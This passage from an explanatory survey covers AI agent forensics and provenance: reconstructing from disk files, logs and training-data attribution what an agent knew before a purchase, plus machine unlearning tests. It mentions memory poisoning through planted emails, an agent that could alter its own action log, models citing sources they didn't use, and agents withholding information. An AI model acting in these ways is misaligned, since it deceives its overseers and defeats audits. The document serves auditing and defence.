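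After each action, Gruber and Hilgert saved an image of the whole disk. A program compared each image with the previous one and listed every file that had appeared, disappeared, or changed its name, contents or timestamps. They filtered out the operating system's background activity, opened the remaining files, and checked the contents against what they had just told the assistant. Since they knew every input, they could work out which action produced which trace. An investigator who arrives after an incident can't repeat this, but can use the resulting catalogue to find and interpret the same files on another machine.

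Almost everything was in one hidden folder in the user's home directory. These files matter most for what the agent knew:

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| `MEMORY.md` and the daily notes | What the agent had written down |
| `USER.md` | What it had learned about the user, such as current projects |
| Session transcripts | Messages, tool calls and their results, and any reasoning the model's provider returned |
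| `sessions.json` | An index of sessions, sometimes with a list of the files loaded into the context |
| Search database | Pieces of the notes, indexed for searching by meaning |
| `openclaw.json` and its backups | Current and earlier settings, including the choice of model |
| Runtime logs, in a separate temporary folder | Events such as the start and end of each tool call |

The transcripts were the richest source. Each tool call has a timestamp and an identifier that reappears on its result, so an investigator can match the two. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript and removes it from the index. If a tool call appears in the logs but not in the transcript, somebody may have tampered with the transcript. Gruber and Hilgert also released a program that merges these sources into a single timeline.

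### Reconstructing Tuesday

Suppose the purchasing agent runs on this version of OpenClaw, and an investigator copies its disk on Friday. She could proceed as follows:

1. **Find the order.** The index leads her to the transcript, which gives the exact time of the order. This supports none of the four senses of knowing yet, but every later step depends on it.
2. **Look for the notice in earlier tool results.** If a mailbox search returned it on Monday, the agent had *read* it on Monday. If it appears in no transcript, including the renamed ones, the agent probably never opened it.
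3. **Check whether it was still in the context.** If the order came later in the same session and the transcript records no compaction in between, the claim that the agent had *read* the notice probably still holds on Tuesday. If there was a compaction, she needs to see whether the summary mentioned the recall.
4. **Rebuild the notes as they stood at the time of the order.** The transcript records what the agent wrote to its files and when. By applying those changes up to the moment of the order, she can tell whether a line about the recall was *stored* by then. Friday's copy of the file can't show that.
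5. **Check whether the agent loaded the line.** A search or file-reading call that returned it on Tuesday, before the order, shows that the agent *read* it then. The list of loaded files is weaker evidence. It names each file and gives the number of characters loaded, which can reveal that the software cut the file short.
6. **Examine the reasoning before the order.** If it quotes the notice's reference number, the model must have *encoded* that number. If it weighs the recall against the instruction to hurry, that is some evidence that the agent *used* the recall. Silence proves little, because written reasoning often omits things that influenced a decision.

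Steps 2 to 5 could distinguish an agent that never opened the notice from one that lost it in a summary or saved it to a file and then forgot it. Distinguishing an agent that ignored the notice from one that withheld it is much harder, and the files help only if they contain reasoning about the recall. The buyer may not have seen that reasoning, because with some models OpenClaw forwards only the text marked as the final answer and keeps the rest in the transcript.

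### What the disk didn't preserve

Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw does not save the exact context it sends to the model, so an investigator has to infer it from other files. The list of loaded files would help most, but it was sometimes missing, and it could describe only the latest state of a session rather than each exchange. If the agent kept working after Tuesday, the list from Friday may contain no information about the order.

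Rebuilding the notes from the transcript recovers only the changes the agent made with its own tools. If an employee added the recall to `MEMORY.md` in a text editor on Wednesday, the transcript would not show it. The file's modification time might be a sign of the edit, but any later change would overwrite that time.

The runtime logs could settle some of these questions, such as which tools the agent had on Tuesday. However, OpenClaw deletes logs more than 24 hours old when its logging system starts up, so Tuesday's logs may well be gone by Friday.

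How much of the agent's reasoning an investigator can read depends on the model's provider. Some models return their full reasoning as plain text. The providers of Claude and Gemini instead return summaries, along with an encrypted version that the investigator can't read. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash insightful and comprehensive. Still, a summary can omit the recall even if the full reasoning discussed it at length, so its absence from a summary is weaker evidence than its absence from the full text.

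The agent also didn't leave the same traces every time. When Gruber and Hilgert repeated a request for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes added a line to a file that it checks periodically. They attribute the differences to randomness in the model's choice of words, small changes in the context, and outside services that respond differently. Settings and folder layouts stayed the same, while reasoning, tool choices and notes varied. So if one file doesn't mention the recall, an investigator can't conclude that the agent failed to record it. Even if she recovered every input, she couldn't be sure that the agent would take the same steps in a rerun.

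The study covers one version of one assistant on one operating system, and leaves out the computer's working memory and network traffic. Some details are out of date. In February the agent was only told to read the two latest daily notes, but OpenClaw's current documentation says a new session loads them automatically. The absence of a tool call to read a note could therefore mean that an older agent never read it, or that a newer one had it loaded automatically. Newer versions also keep some record of where memories came from, as OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* describes.

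### A note can be stale, wrong or planted

If the investigator finds the line "valve approved for use" in the agent's notes, that shows somebody or something wrote those words, but not that the valve was approved on Tuesday.

A note in an agent's memory may be out of date. In an example from *StaleBench* (2026), an agent stores that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe, and later that he rides for TotalEnergies. A search for Sagan's current team matches both notes about equally well. Across the benchmark's real facts, the search returned the outdated version 53% of the time. Similarly, if an agent stored a valve's approval in March and its recall on Monday, a search could return the old approval because both notes name the valve. *STALE* (2026) tests a subtler case, in which a new observation invalidates an old note without directly contradicting it.

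Agents also write down things that were never true. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 agents on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with text files as their only memory from one hour to the next. One agent falsely recorded that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. Another attributed a ring's long flight to its aerodynamic shape, although the simulation has no aerodynamics. A third recorded 50 juggling catches, then checked the timings and realised that the objects had never left its hands.

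Finally, an attacker can plant a note, for instance by sending the agent an email that it copies into its memory. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents with lasting memory, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) note that such a note may take effect long after the attacker's session ends. They say hardly any current systems check a note before it enters the live memory. According to OpenClaw's *memory architecture*, newer versions label each entry in the memory index by origin, so that text from a web page doesn't count as something the owner said.

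A false note can still be good evidence of what information the agent had. If the transcript shows the agent writing "valve recalled" on Monday, it had that information on Monday, whether or not the recall notice was genuine.

### Why retrieval doesn't show use

Many agents search their memory before each task and load a fixed number of notes. A log of these searches shows which notes the agent read. Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, proves that if the agent always loads the same number of notes, comparing how often it succeeded with and without them cannot show which notes made a difference, however many entries the log has.

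Suppose an agent has four notes and always loads two. In the simplest model, its chance of success is a baseline plus a contribution from each loaded note. Here are two different accounts of the same agent:

| | Baseline | Note A | Note B | Note C | Note D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First account | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Second account | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

If the agent loads A and B, the first account predicts 0.4 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.5, and the second predicts 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.5. The accounts also give the same prediction for every other pair, because the second adds 0.1 for each of the two loaded notes and subtracts 0.2 from the baseline. Note A is useless in the first account and helpful in the second, and testing more pairs cannot show which is right. Loading A alone can, because the first account then predicts 0.4 and the second predicts 0.3.

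Behnam checked 55 configurations of 14 standard memory benchmarks and found none in which the log was enough to determine the value of even one note. On one collection of questions, varying how many notes the agent loads and including relevant ones it has rarely loaded raised the share of notes with a determinable value from 0.1% to 79.7%, but lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points.

The theorem concerns a note's average contribution to success, but the manager wants to know about a single order, and her evidence is even weaker. If the agent loaded the line about the recall with four others and then bought the valve, she can't tell from the log whether that line had any effect.

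### Removing a note and running the agent again

An experimenter can test whether a note has an effect by deleting or changing it and rerunning the agent. Cloos and colleagues did this with three of their island agents. They erased every mention of one piece of knowledge from an agent's files, then compared the edited agent with an intact copy over five one-hour runs on each of four tasks.

One task was to build as many towers of five blocks as possible. The island starts with 12 blocks, enough for two towers, but an agent can make more by throwing a rock hard enough. Erasing this trick from one agent's notes cut its average from six towers to two and left its scores on the other tasks unchanged. Erasing the false belief about stacking let another agent build a taller tower. Erasing a third agent's note about jumping before a throw increased the time it took to land a block on a high platform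 from one minute to 19.

This is strong evidence that the agents *used* these notes, since the model's weights were the same in both versions. With only five runs per version, the experiment could detect large effects but might easily have missed small ones. It also tested new tasks, whereas an investigator applying the method to Tuesday's order needs Tuesday's context. If nobody saved it, she is testing her own reconstruction. She also has to compare rates over many reruns, because whether the agent warns the buyer can vary between runs for reasons unrelated to the note.

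If she can see the model's word probabilities, she can measure an influence that was too weak to change the order. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) scores an item $i$ in the record by how much its removal changes the probability of the action:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{|y|}\Big[\log p(y \mid \tau) - \log p(y \mid \tau^{(-i)})\Big]$$

Here $y$ is the text of the action, $|y|$ is its length in tokens, $\tau$ is everything that came before it, and $\tau^{(-i)}$ is $\tau$ without the item. Suppose the choice to order comes down to one token, with probability 0.6 when the note about the recall is present and 0.95 when it is removed. The score is $\log 0.6 - \log 0.95 = -0.46$. The negative sign means that the note made the order less likely, so the model took it into account, although the agent still ordered the valve. A score near zero would suggest that the agent ignored the note,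 or that it withheld the recall and would have placed the order regardless.

A test that removes one note at a time can also miss a note that matters, as *MeClear* (2026) explains. Suppose the recall appears in both `MEMORY.md` and Monday's notes, and either line is enough to make the agent warn the buyer. Removing either line alone changes nothing, so both score zero, even though the agent would give no warning if both were gone. Cloos and colleagues avoided this by erasing every mention.

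An experimenter who doesn't know which notes overlap can use the Shapley value, which averages a note's effect over every order of adding the notes. In half of these orders, the line in `MEMORY.md` comes first and raises the chance of a warning from 0 to 1. In the other half it comes second and adds nothing, so its Shapley value is 0.5. The number of combinations doubles with each additional note, reaching 1,024 for ten notes, so in practice researchers test only a sample.

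An agent may misunderstand a note even if changing the note changes its action. Deleting the recall note, for example, might make the agent less cautious about every purchase. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) tests for this in robots by swapping one complete history for another, keeping the current input identical, and checking whether each action suits its own history. The investigator could similarly replace the note with one about a recall of a different valve. An agent that had matched the recall to the order should then buy the original valve without hesitation, while one that merely reacts to the word "recall" would still hold back.

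Removal tests can also help find planted notes. *MemAudit* (2026) looks for them after an attack has succeeded. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes *MemAudit*'s method as combining how much each note influences the harmful behaviour with how well it fits the rest of the memory. On a question-answering task, cleaning the memory this way reduced the attack's success rate from 70% to 0% for GPT-4o and from 70% to 10% for DeepSeek. Deleting notes at random, or deleting the ones the agent retrieved most often, worked less well. *DriftGuard* adds that such methods usually need extra runs or offline analysis, which makes them hard to use while an agent is working.

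### How often agents support such an audit

Ding and colleagues argue that an agent with lasting memory should keep a record of the information it had at each point and its reasons for acting. They classified 435 works on such agents by the operations each one deals with:

| Operation | Works out of 435 |
|---|---|
| Retrieving stored information | 269 |
| Writing it | 200 |
| Auditing how the agent used it | 88 |
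| Undoing the effects of a bad entry | 27 |

Ding and colleagues don't present these counts as a census of the field, and a work can count towards auditing without providing a working audit tool. But most of their search rounds targeted governance research, so the shortage is probably real. They found no work that measured how well an agent recovers after its memory is corrupted.

An audit tool can't recover records that the agent never kept. Gruber and Hilgert cite an earlier examination of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for groups of agents. That examination recovered no structured record of tool calls, partly because AutoGen had abandoned its runtime logging. Scientific research agents have a similar gap. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 such systems and found that code had been released for 83%, but the random seeds or execution traces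 needed to reproduce a run had been released for only 38%.

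## Recording where an agent's information came from

Developers can make an agent's software record, during the run, where each piece of information came from and what the agent produced from it. Computer scientists call such a record provenance. Without it, an investigator who copies the purchasing agent's disk on Friday has to reconstruct Tuesday's order from files that the software kept for other reasons. Provenance saves her much of that work.

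### A run as a graph

A common starting point is PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013. It represents provenance as a graph with three kinds of node. An *entity* is a piece of data, such as the recall notice. An *activity* is something that happened, such as a mailbox search. An *agent* is the person or program responsible for an activity. Labelled arrows connect the nodes. If the search returned the notice, one arrow records that the search generated this copy. If the software then put the copy into the context for the step that wrote the order, another arrow records that this step used it.

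*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends this standard to agents built on language models by adding activities for running a tool and calling a model. It links each model call to its prompt, its response, and a description of the model, including settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. A developer adds a one-line marker to each tool's code and sends model calls through a small recording program. The software then saves every input and output automatically.

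Souza and colleagues demonstrated the system on a workflow that imitates metal 3D printing. Sensors measure each printed layer, a physics model predicts the results of several settings for the next one, and GPT-4o chooses among them. Each choice becomes an input to the next, so one mistake can spread through the rest of the print. Someone who notices an odd choice at layer 2 can follow the graph's arrows back to the exact prompt and response, or forward to the later layers it affected. They call the evaluation preliminary. It shows that people can query the graph this way, but doesn't measure how often the answers identify the true cause.

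One of those questions is which input data led an agent to a particular decision. The arrows aren't enough to answer it fully, because a prompt may contain ten documents of which only one made a difference, and the graph connects all ten to the response in the same way.

### Support and influence

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from events that influenced it. A false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it, and a document can support a claim even if no agent has ever opened it, because support depends only on the content of the document and the claim.

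They define nine relations that an arrow can express. These five matter most for the recall notice:

| Relation | What it would mean here | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| USE | The software supplied the notice to the step that wrote the order | Read the log |
| DERIVE | The agent copied or summarised part of the notice in a later text | Compare the two texts |
| DEPEND-ON | The step would have gone differently without the notice | Remove the notice and rerun |
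| TRIGGER | The step happened only because of the notice | Remove the notice and rerun, unless the software itself starts the step |
| SUPPORT | The notice, taken at its word, justifies a claim | Have a person or a model judge the two texts |

The name USE is slightly misleading, because USE records only that the software supplied a text. It therefore corresponds to the claim that the agent *read* the notice, while the claim that the agent *used* the notice requires DEPEND-ON or TRIGGER.

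Suppose a buyer asks for enough valves to last the week, and the agent orders one. In one version of Tuesday, the agent would have ordered ten if it hadn't seen the notice. In another version, it would have ordered one anyway. A log of either version gives the same graph:

- The mailbox search generated a copy of the notice.
- The ordering step used that copy, the buyer's request and the instruction to hurry.
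- The ordering step generated an order for one valve and a one-line confirmation.

The version in which the notice influenced the order needs one more arrow, labelled DEPEND-ON, from the ordering step to the notice. An investigator can't get this arrow from the log. She would have to rerun the step many times without the notice and see whether the agent started ordering ten. In the version where the agent only retrieved the notice, she would find no difference and leave the arrow out.

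If the manager asks on Friday and the agent replies that the valve was under recall, the notice supports that reply in both versions, so an auditor who checked only whether the agent's statements had good sources would miss the difference between the versions. The notice would support the reply even if it were forged, since SUPPORT takes the source's content as given.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing automated checks of the citations in agents' reports, which it describes in *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI*. A language model compares each citation with the cited document and checks whether the source backs the claim, whether the report gives the source's full message, and whether the source is strong enough for a claim of that kind. The software saves each verdict with its reasons. NIST calls these checks probes, but they don't read activations.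 The verdicts are useful for deciding whether to trust a report, but even a perfect set wouldn't show where the agent got its information, because it could write a sentence from what it learned in training and then find a source that happens to support it.

### What existing systems record

Wang and colleagues started from 15 works and followed citations in both directions until they had 71, about a third of them from 2026. They found three gaps.

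Few systems keep a detailed record of where an agent's information came from and use it for more than one or two purposes. Systems that check claims against sources mostly cover retrieved documents and final answers, and leave out tools and memory. Systems that track untrusted data into tool calls often don't check whether the evidence supports the agent's claims. None of the memory systems compared fully handles conflicts between notes or checks notes against evidence.

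None of the 25 benchmarks in their catalogue tests the whole chain, from evidence and tool results through memory and intermediate claims to actions and the repair of mistakes. Such a benchmark would be hard to build because one run can have several reasonable graphs. For example, annotators may disagree about whether a step depended on a passage that was present but unnecessary, which is the question about the recall notice.

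The survey also found little evidence that systems protect their records from later changes. A company that operates an agent could usually edit, shorten or reorder its log. This matters a great deal to an outside auditor, though it may not matter to a developer debugging her own system.

Wang and colleagues chose the works themselves, and nobody else independently checked their ratings. They warn that a system missing from their tables may still exist.

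### Who writes the record

The weakest record is the one the agent writes about itself. If its report cites the recall notice, the citation shows only that the agent claimed the notice as a source. Wang and colleagues treat links inferred from the agent's written reasoning the same way, since a model can cite a passage it didn't use or act on a note it never mentions.

A recorder inside the agent's program, as in *PROV-AGENT*, doesn't depend on the agent's honesty. It can also save the exact prompt for each model call, which OpenClaw doesn't do. But it covers only the tools and model calls that a developer has connected to it. If somebody adds a mailbox tool and forgets the marker, the agent can read the notice and the graph won't show the tool's activity.

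*K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source research assistant that runs on a scientist's own computer and keeps two records. The agent writes a notebook of its hypotheses, methods and conclusions. Separately, the application logs each of the agent's actions, including the tool, its inputs, the time, the model, and the files the action read or wrote. The agent has no tool for writing to this log.

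The log also stores a fingerprint of each file, a short code computed from the file's contents with a standard function called SHA-256. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint. If the purchasing agent had read a file of recalls on Tuesday, an investigator could compare Tuesday's fingerprint with that of Friday's file to check whether the file had changed since the agent read it.

The application also labels how it knows about each link between an action and a file:

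- **Observed.** The tool named the file, or a comparison of the folder before and after a command showed a change that only this command could have made.
- **Inferred.** The file changed, but a neighbouring action might have been responsible.
- **Declared.** Only the model asserted the link. The application never upgrades this label.

These labels are sensible, but the method records what an agent wrote better than what it read. Comparing a folder before and after a command can reveal a file that a script changed, but not one that the script only opened. Brueckner and colleagues acknowledge that what a command did internally remains unknown. They also note that the recorder can miss a change that keeps a file's size and modification time the same, and that it doesn't yet record work on rented remote machines.

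The log is a text file in the project folder, and the agent can run commands with the researcher's permissions. The agent could therefore presumably use a command to alter the log, even though it has no tool designed for that.

Fingerprints of files don't reveal such a change, but a hash chain can. The title of *K-Dense BYOK* describes its notebook as hash-chained. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint before it:

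$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, e_n)$$

Here $e_n$ is the text of entry $n$, $h_n$ is its fingerprint, and $H$ is a function such as SHA-256. If somebody deletes Monday's entry about the recall, the fingerprints of all later entries stop matching. Someone who controls the whole log could still hide the deletion by recomputing every later fingerprint. To prevent this, the company could send the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every evening. If somebody then rewrote Monday's entries on Friday, the recomputed fingerprints would not match the one the auditor received on Monday night.

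A hash chain protects an entry once it is written, but doesn't make it true. Wang and colleagues point out that a protected record can still contain a wrong judgement about what supported what.

### Retrievals that leave no record

A note can enter an agent's context without a tool call, as OpenClaw's daily notes do. Some agents' software also looks up relevant notes and inserts them itself. A log of tool calls alone therefore won't show every note the agent received.

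Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, measured the difference using values planted in an agent's memory. When the agent could get the value only through a tool, the log showed a retrieval before the action in all 289 runs in which the agent acted on the value. In one comparison on GPT-4.1, the log showed the retrieval in all 39 such runs when the agent used a tool, and in none of the 57 when the software inserted the value. Developers can make the software log its own lookups too, so that these retrievals also appear in the log.

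A logged retrieval also doesn't show when an agent first had the information. In another of Leong's experiments, the agent fetched the value from memory in all 108 trials where the memory contained it, even though the value was already in its context. If the purchasing agent's log shows that it looked up the recall on Tuesday afternoon, the notice may already have been in its context that morning.

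A retrieval followed by an action also doesn't show that the retrieval caused the action, because agents routinely look things up before they act. In Leong's tests, between 25% and 58% of harmless sessions, depending on the model, had the same sequence of a retrieval and then a message.

### From a stored note to a justified statement

Suppose the agent's memory contains the line "The buyer accepts recalled valves". Even if a log shows that the agent had read the line by Tuesday, the agent may not have been entitled to rely on it.

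He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, separate six questions that people easily confuse:

| Question | For the line about the buyer | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Is the line part of the agent's accepted memory? | Whether it is true or still valid |
| Authorship | Did the named sender really write the message behind it? | Whether the sender was honest or right |
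| Support | Do the sources behind it meet the rules for stating it as fact? | Whether those sources are correct or complete |
| Stance | Does the memory mark it as an observation, a report or a guess? | Whether it is correct |
| Disclosure | May the agent reveal it to this person for this purpose? | Whether anyone else may see it |
| Truth | Does the buyer accept recalled valves? | |

Their software handles the first five questions and doesn't try to decide the last.

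He and Yu describe how a line like this could get into memory. An agent reads a claim in an untrusted document that the user prefers to make data public. Later, a model condenses the agent's recent experience into a profile of the user, which keeps the claim but not its source. In another session, the agent tells the user, "You asked me to share this information publicly." The line has passed the test of admission, even though it didn't come from anyone the agent should trust.

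Copies can make such a line look better supported than it is. A summary, a search result and a paraphrase may all go back to a single email, so they shouldn't count as three witnesses. He and Yu trace each entry back to its original sources and treat two entries as independent only if they have none in common. If $R_u$ and $R_v$ are the sets of accepted original sources of entries $u$ and $v$, neither set can be empty, and

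$$R_u \cap R_v = \varnothing$$

For example, a note based on the email and a note based on both the email and a phone call aren't independent, because they share the email.

He and Yu tested their rules on 24 cases they wrote by hand. In 19, the agent was about to make a statement it shouldn't make without qualification, and in the other five the statement was well supported. The software stopped all 19 and allowed all five. A simpler rule that relied on source labels stopped only one of the 19. The cases were already in a structured form, so the test shows that the software follows its rules, but not that a language model could reliably extract such cases from real conversations.

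Except for admission, these questions matter more for deciding whether to blame an agent than for establishing what it knew. If an agent ordered the valve because a forged email had persuaded it that the buyer didn't mind, its information was false but, from its point of view, relevant.

He and Yu leave the model's weights out of this scheme because nobody can list what the weights contain. A sentence isn't part of the agent's history just because the model can produce it.

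### Tracing knowledge back to training

The purchasing agent may have learned during training that valves of this make tend to fail. A graph of Tuesday's run can't show the source of that information because the graph ends at a node for the model. Anyone who wants to trace it further needs to examine the training data.

The simplest approach is to search the training data directly, though this works only for models whose developers make the data available. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. It searches all 3.2 billion training documents (4.6 trillion tokens) for passages that match parts of a model's answer word for word.

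To do this quickly, the tool relies on an index that sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it, rather like a dictionary. Someone looking up "valves of this make tend to fail" would find the place where that phrase belongs. One of the two neighbouring entries must share the longest opening with it, perhaps "valves of this make tend to leak". A single lookup therefore finds the longest match from any starting point. The tool then proceeds as follows:

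1. Find the longest matches from every position in the answer, and drop any that lie inside a longer one.
2. Keep the matches made up of the least likely combinations of words, up to one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each match.
4. Rank the documents by how relevant they are to the question and answer.

When OLMo wrote that "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool found those words in the training data and linked to a web page that contained them. Such searches took 4.5 seconds on average for answers of about 458 tokens.

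Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused or supports the answer. The model may have learned the fact from hundreds of other pages that word it differently. A search for exact words can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. A method scored 100% if the true source always came first in its results and 50% if it always came second. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on those longer than 15 it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method.

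### Estimating influence

Influence methods try to estimate how much a training document contributed to an answer. The direct test would be to train the model again without the document, but this is far too expensive for a large model. Many methods instead use gradients, which describe how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error on a text. If training on a document moves the weights in a direction that also reduces the error on the answer, the document gets a positive score. In its simplest form, the score is

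$$s = g_{\text{document}} \cdot g_{\text{answer}}$$

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradient for the answer is (2, 1). A service bulletin with the gradient (1, 2) scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, so training on it should have made the answer more likely. A sales brochure with the gradient (−1, 1) scores −1, so training on it should have made the answer slightly less likely. More elaborate versions also account for how changes to different weights interact.

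Different methods often identify different documents as influential. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. The methods relied on gradients, the model's internal states, separate models that measure similarity of meaning, or only shared words. Methods of the same type agreed moderately well. Agreement between types was low and varied by task, but was consistent across models. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that each type captures a different aspect of influence.

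This is a serious problem for an investigator, because two reasonable methods could point her to different documents, and she cannot assume that either is right. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that several recent studies found only a weak connection between influence estimates and what happened when researchers removed or reweighted training examples.

### Was this text in the training data?

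When a developer keeps its training data secret, an outsider can try a membership test, which uses the model's behaviour to guess whether a particular text was in the data. One simple version relies on models' tendency to assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on.

Membership tests can seem better than they are if the texts from the training data are all from before 2024 and the others are all from after, because a test can then succeed by recognising the texts' age. *CheckMIABench* (2026) avoids this by using Pythia, a family of open models whose developers recorded the order of the training data. It takes a copy of each model from late in its first pass through the data and compares texts the model had already processed with texts it hadn't. As a check, methods that used only the texts, without the model, did no better than chance. The membership tests didn't do significantly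 better than chance either, for any model between 70 million and 2.8 billion weights.

*OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports slightly more encouraging results. It covers several stages of training, matches the two groups of texts on three characteristics, and removes supposedly new texts that do appear in the training data. The best test reached an AUC of 0.68, so its result for a single document is still weak evidence. Selected mathematical texts were much easier to detect than any other kind.

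Even a perfect membership test would only partly show what a model knows. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) explains that a text outside the training data may overlap heavily with texts in it, while a paraphrase may preserve the information without matching the original. A model could therefore have learned about the faulty valves without processing the manufacturer's bulletin. It could also have processed the bulletin once and retained nothing. An investigator who wants to know whether the information is stored in the weights would do better to test the model's answers or probe its activations.

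### The cost of a full record

Saving everything an agent processes takes a lot of space. If an agent makes 500 model calls with a context of 100,000 tokens each, and a token takes about four bytes, the contexts alone fill 200 megabytes. Storing only what changed between calls would reduce this considerably, but the records of many agents would still take up a lot of space. *K-Dense BYOK* therefore limits its log by not fingerprinting files larger than 512 megabytes and by shortening tool inputs longer than four kilobytes. The log marks where this has happened, so an investigator knows that something is missing. Searching training data takes far more space, and OLMoTrace keeps its index on 40 terabytes of fast disks.

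Privacy may be a bigger obstacle. To prove that the purchasing agent had read the recall notice, the company might have to keep a copy of everything the agent found in its mailbox, including contracts, passwords and personal messages. Wang and colleagues recommend collecting less, restricting access and setting time limits for deletion. They also acknowledge that the company might then delete what an auditor later needs.

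As a partial compromise, the company could delete the text of each retrieved message but keep its fingerprint in a protected log. If a dispute arose, the manager could compute the fingerprint of the original notice and look for it among Tuesday's retrievals. This would work only if she still had the notice in exactly the form the agent received, and she could learn little from the log about messages she didn't already have.

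The manager also couldn't learn from more detailed logs whether the notice influenced the order. Wang and colleagues advise developers who want an auditable agent to log each step, and to put their remaining resources into the ability to rerun steps and into careful human judgements of support. Recording every token would take more resources and still not show what a decision depended on. Provenance is therefore much better evidence that an agent had the opportunity to know something than that it took the information in. A saved copy of the agent's state would help the manager more than a longer log, because she could rerun the order step without the notice.

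## Showing that an agent does not know something

Suppose the buyer complains that the purchasing agent ordered the valve despite knowing about the recall, and the company that runs the agent wants to show that the agent didn't know. This may be fairly easy if somebody saved the agent's context and memory files on Tuesday, because they contain a finite amount of text that anyone can search for the recall notice. Nobody can search a model's weights this way, but developers and evaluators often want to show that the weights lack something, such as dangerous technical information or the outcome of an event the model is supposed to predict.

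### What a failed search is worth

A single success can show that an agent has a piece of information. If it gives the notice's six-digit reference number in one of 1,000 conversations, it almost certainly had the number, because 1,000 guesses would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including it.

A thousand failures show much less. Suppose the agent has the same chance $p$ of giving the number in each conversation, and the conversations are independent. The chance that it never gives the number is $(1-p)^{1000}$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for $p$:

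$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

An evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 0.3%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same result. The limit applies only to this question, with this wording and these sampling settings. It may also be too high, since a model that gives a dangerous answer 0.3% of the time would give it about 3,000 times in a million conversations.

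The limit concerns how often the agent produces the number. An agent may have the number and never produce it, just as the models Gekhman and colleagues tested never wrote some of the answers the researchers' probe identified.

As with a denial, a failed search is stronger evidence if the same search usually succeeds when the information is there. If an evaluator starts with a 50% chance that the model has the information, a failed search lowers it to 9% when the search works on 90% of models known to have the information, but only to 41% when it works on 30%. She can estimate the success rate by running the search on test models with a known secret, but the estimate will be too high if their secrets are easier to find than the one she is looking for.

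### Removing what a model has learned

Developers use machine unlearning to remove information from a trained model without training a new one from scratch. A common method trains the model on two sets of text at once, making the "forget" text less likely and keeping the model's performance on the "retain" text. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

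Each $\mathcal{L}$ on the right is the model's prediction error on one set, and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to the retain text. Afterwards the model may no longer answer questions about the forget text, either because it has lost the information or because it has only learned not to give it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, defined the difference exactly. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The correct answer is 1948. Unlearning has removed this fact only if the weights would look the same had the answer been 1949. In symbols, the mutual information between the correct answer $Y$ and the weights after unlearning, $U(\theta)$, is zero:

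$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

Deeb and Roger devised a practical test of whether unlearning removes information from a model's weights. They chose facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Learning when other events happened doesn't teach a model when the World Health Organization was founded, so if the retrained model answers correctly more often than chance, the information was still in the weights.

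For facts that the models had learned in their original training, accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining returned to at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same retraining, with all three unlearning methods. For invented birthdays that the models had learned only through fine-tuning, the figure was below 35% for two of the methods. A model guessing among four options would get about a quarter of the answers right, so those two methods may have removed most of the birthdays. Deeb and Roger warn that tests on fine-tuned facts can therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is.

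Passing their test doesn't prove that the facts were removed either. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others.

Some other tests don't strictly separate the facts used for retraining from those used for testing. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some evaluations put so much new information into the model that they may reteach it the facts. They conclude that current evaluations may both overstate and understate how well unlearning works.

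A correct guess can also be mistaken for remembered knowledge. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, because most earlier tests had used only the model's most likely answer. An answer that a model gives once in 200 attempts has a 47% chance of appearing at least once in 128. One question asked which number would replace 666 on a bus route to Hel, in Poland. Several models that had supposedly forgotten the answer, 669, gave it within 64 attempts. But so did a model that had never trained on the source article, presumably because 669 is a natural guess.

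The same problem affects their results on questions about invented authors. The table gives the average share of questions for which at least one sampled answer implied the correct one:

| Model | 1 sample | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|
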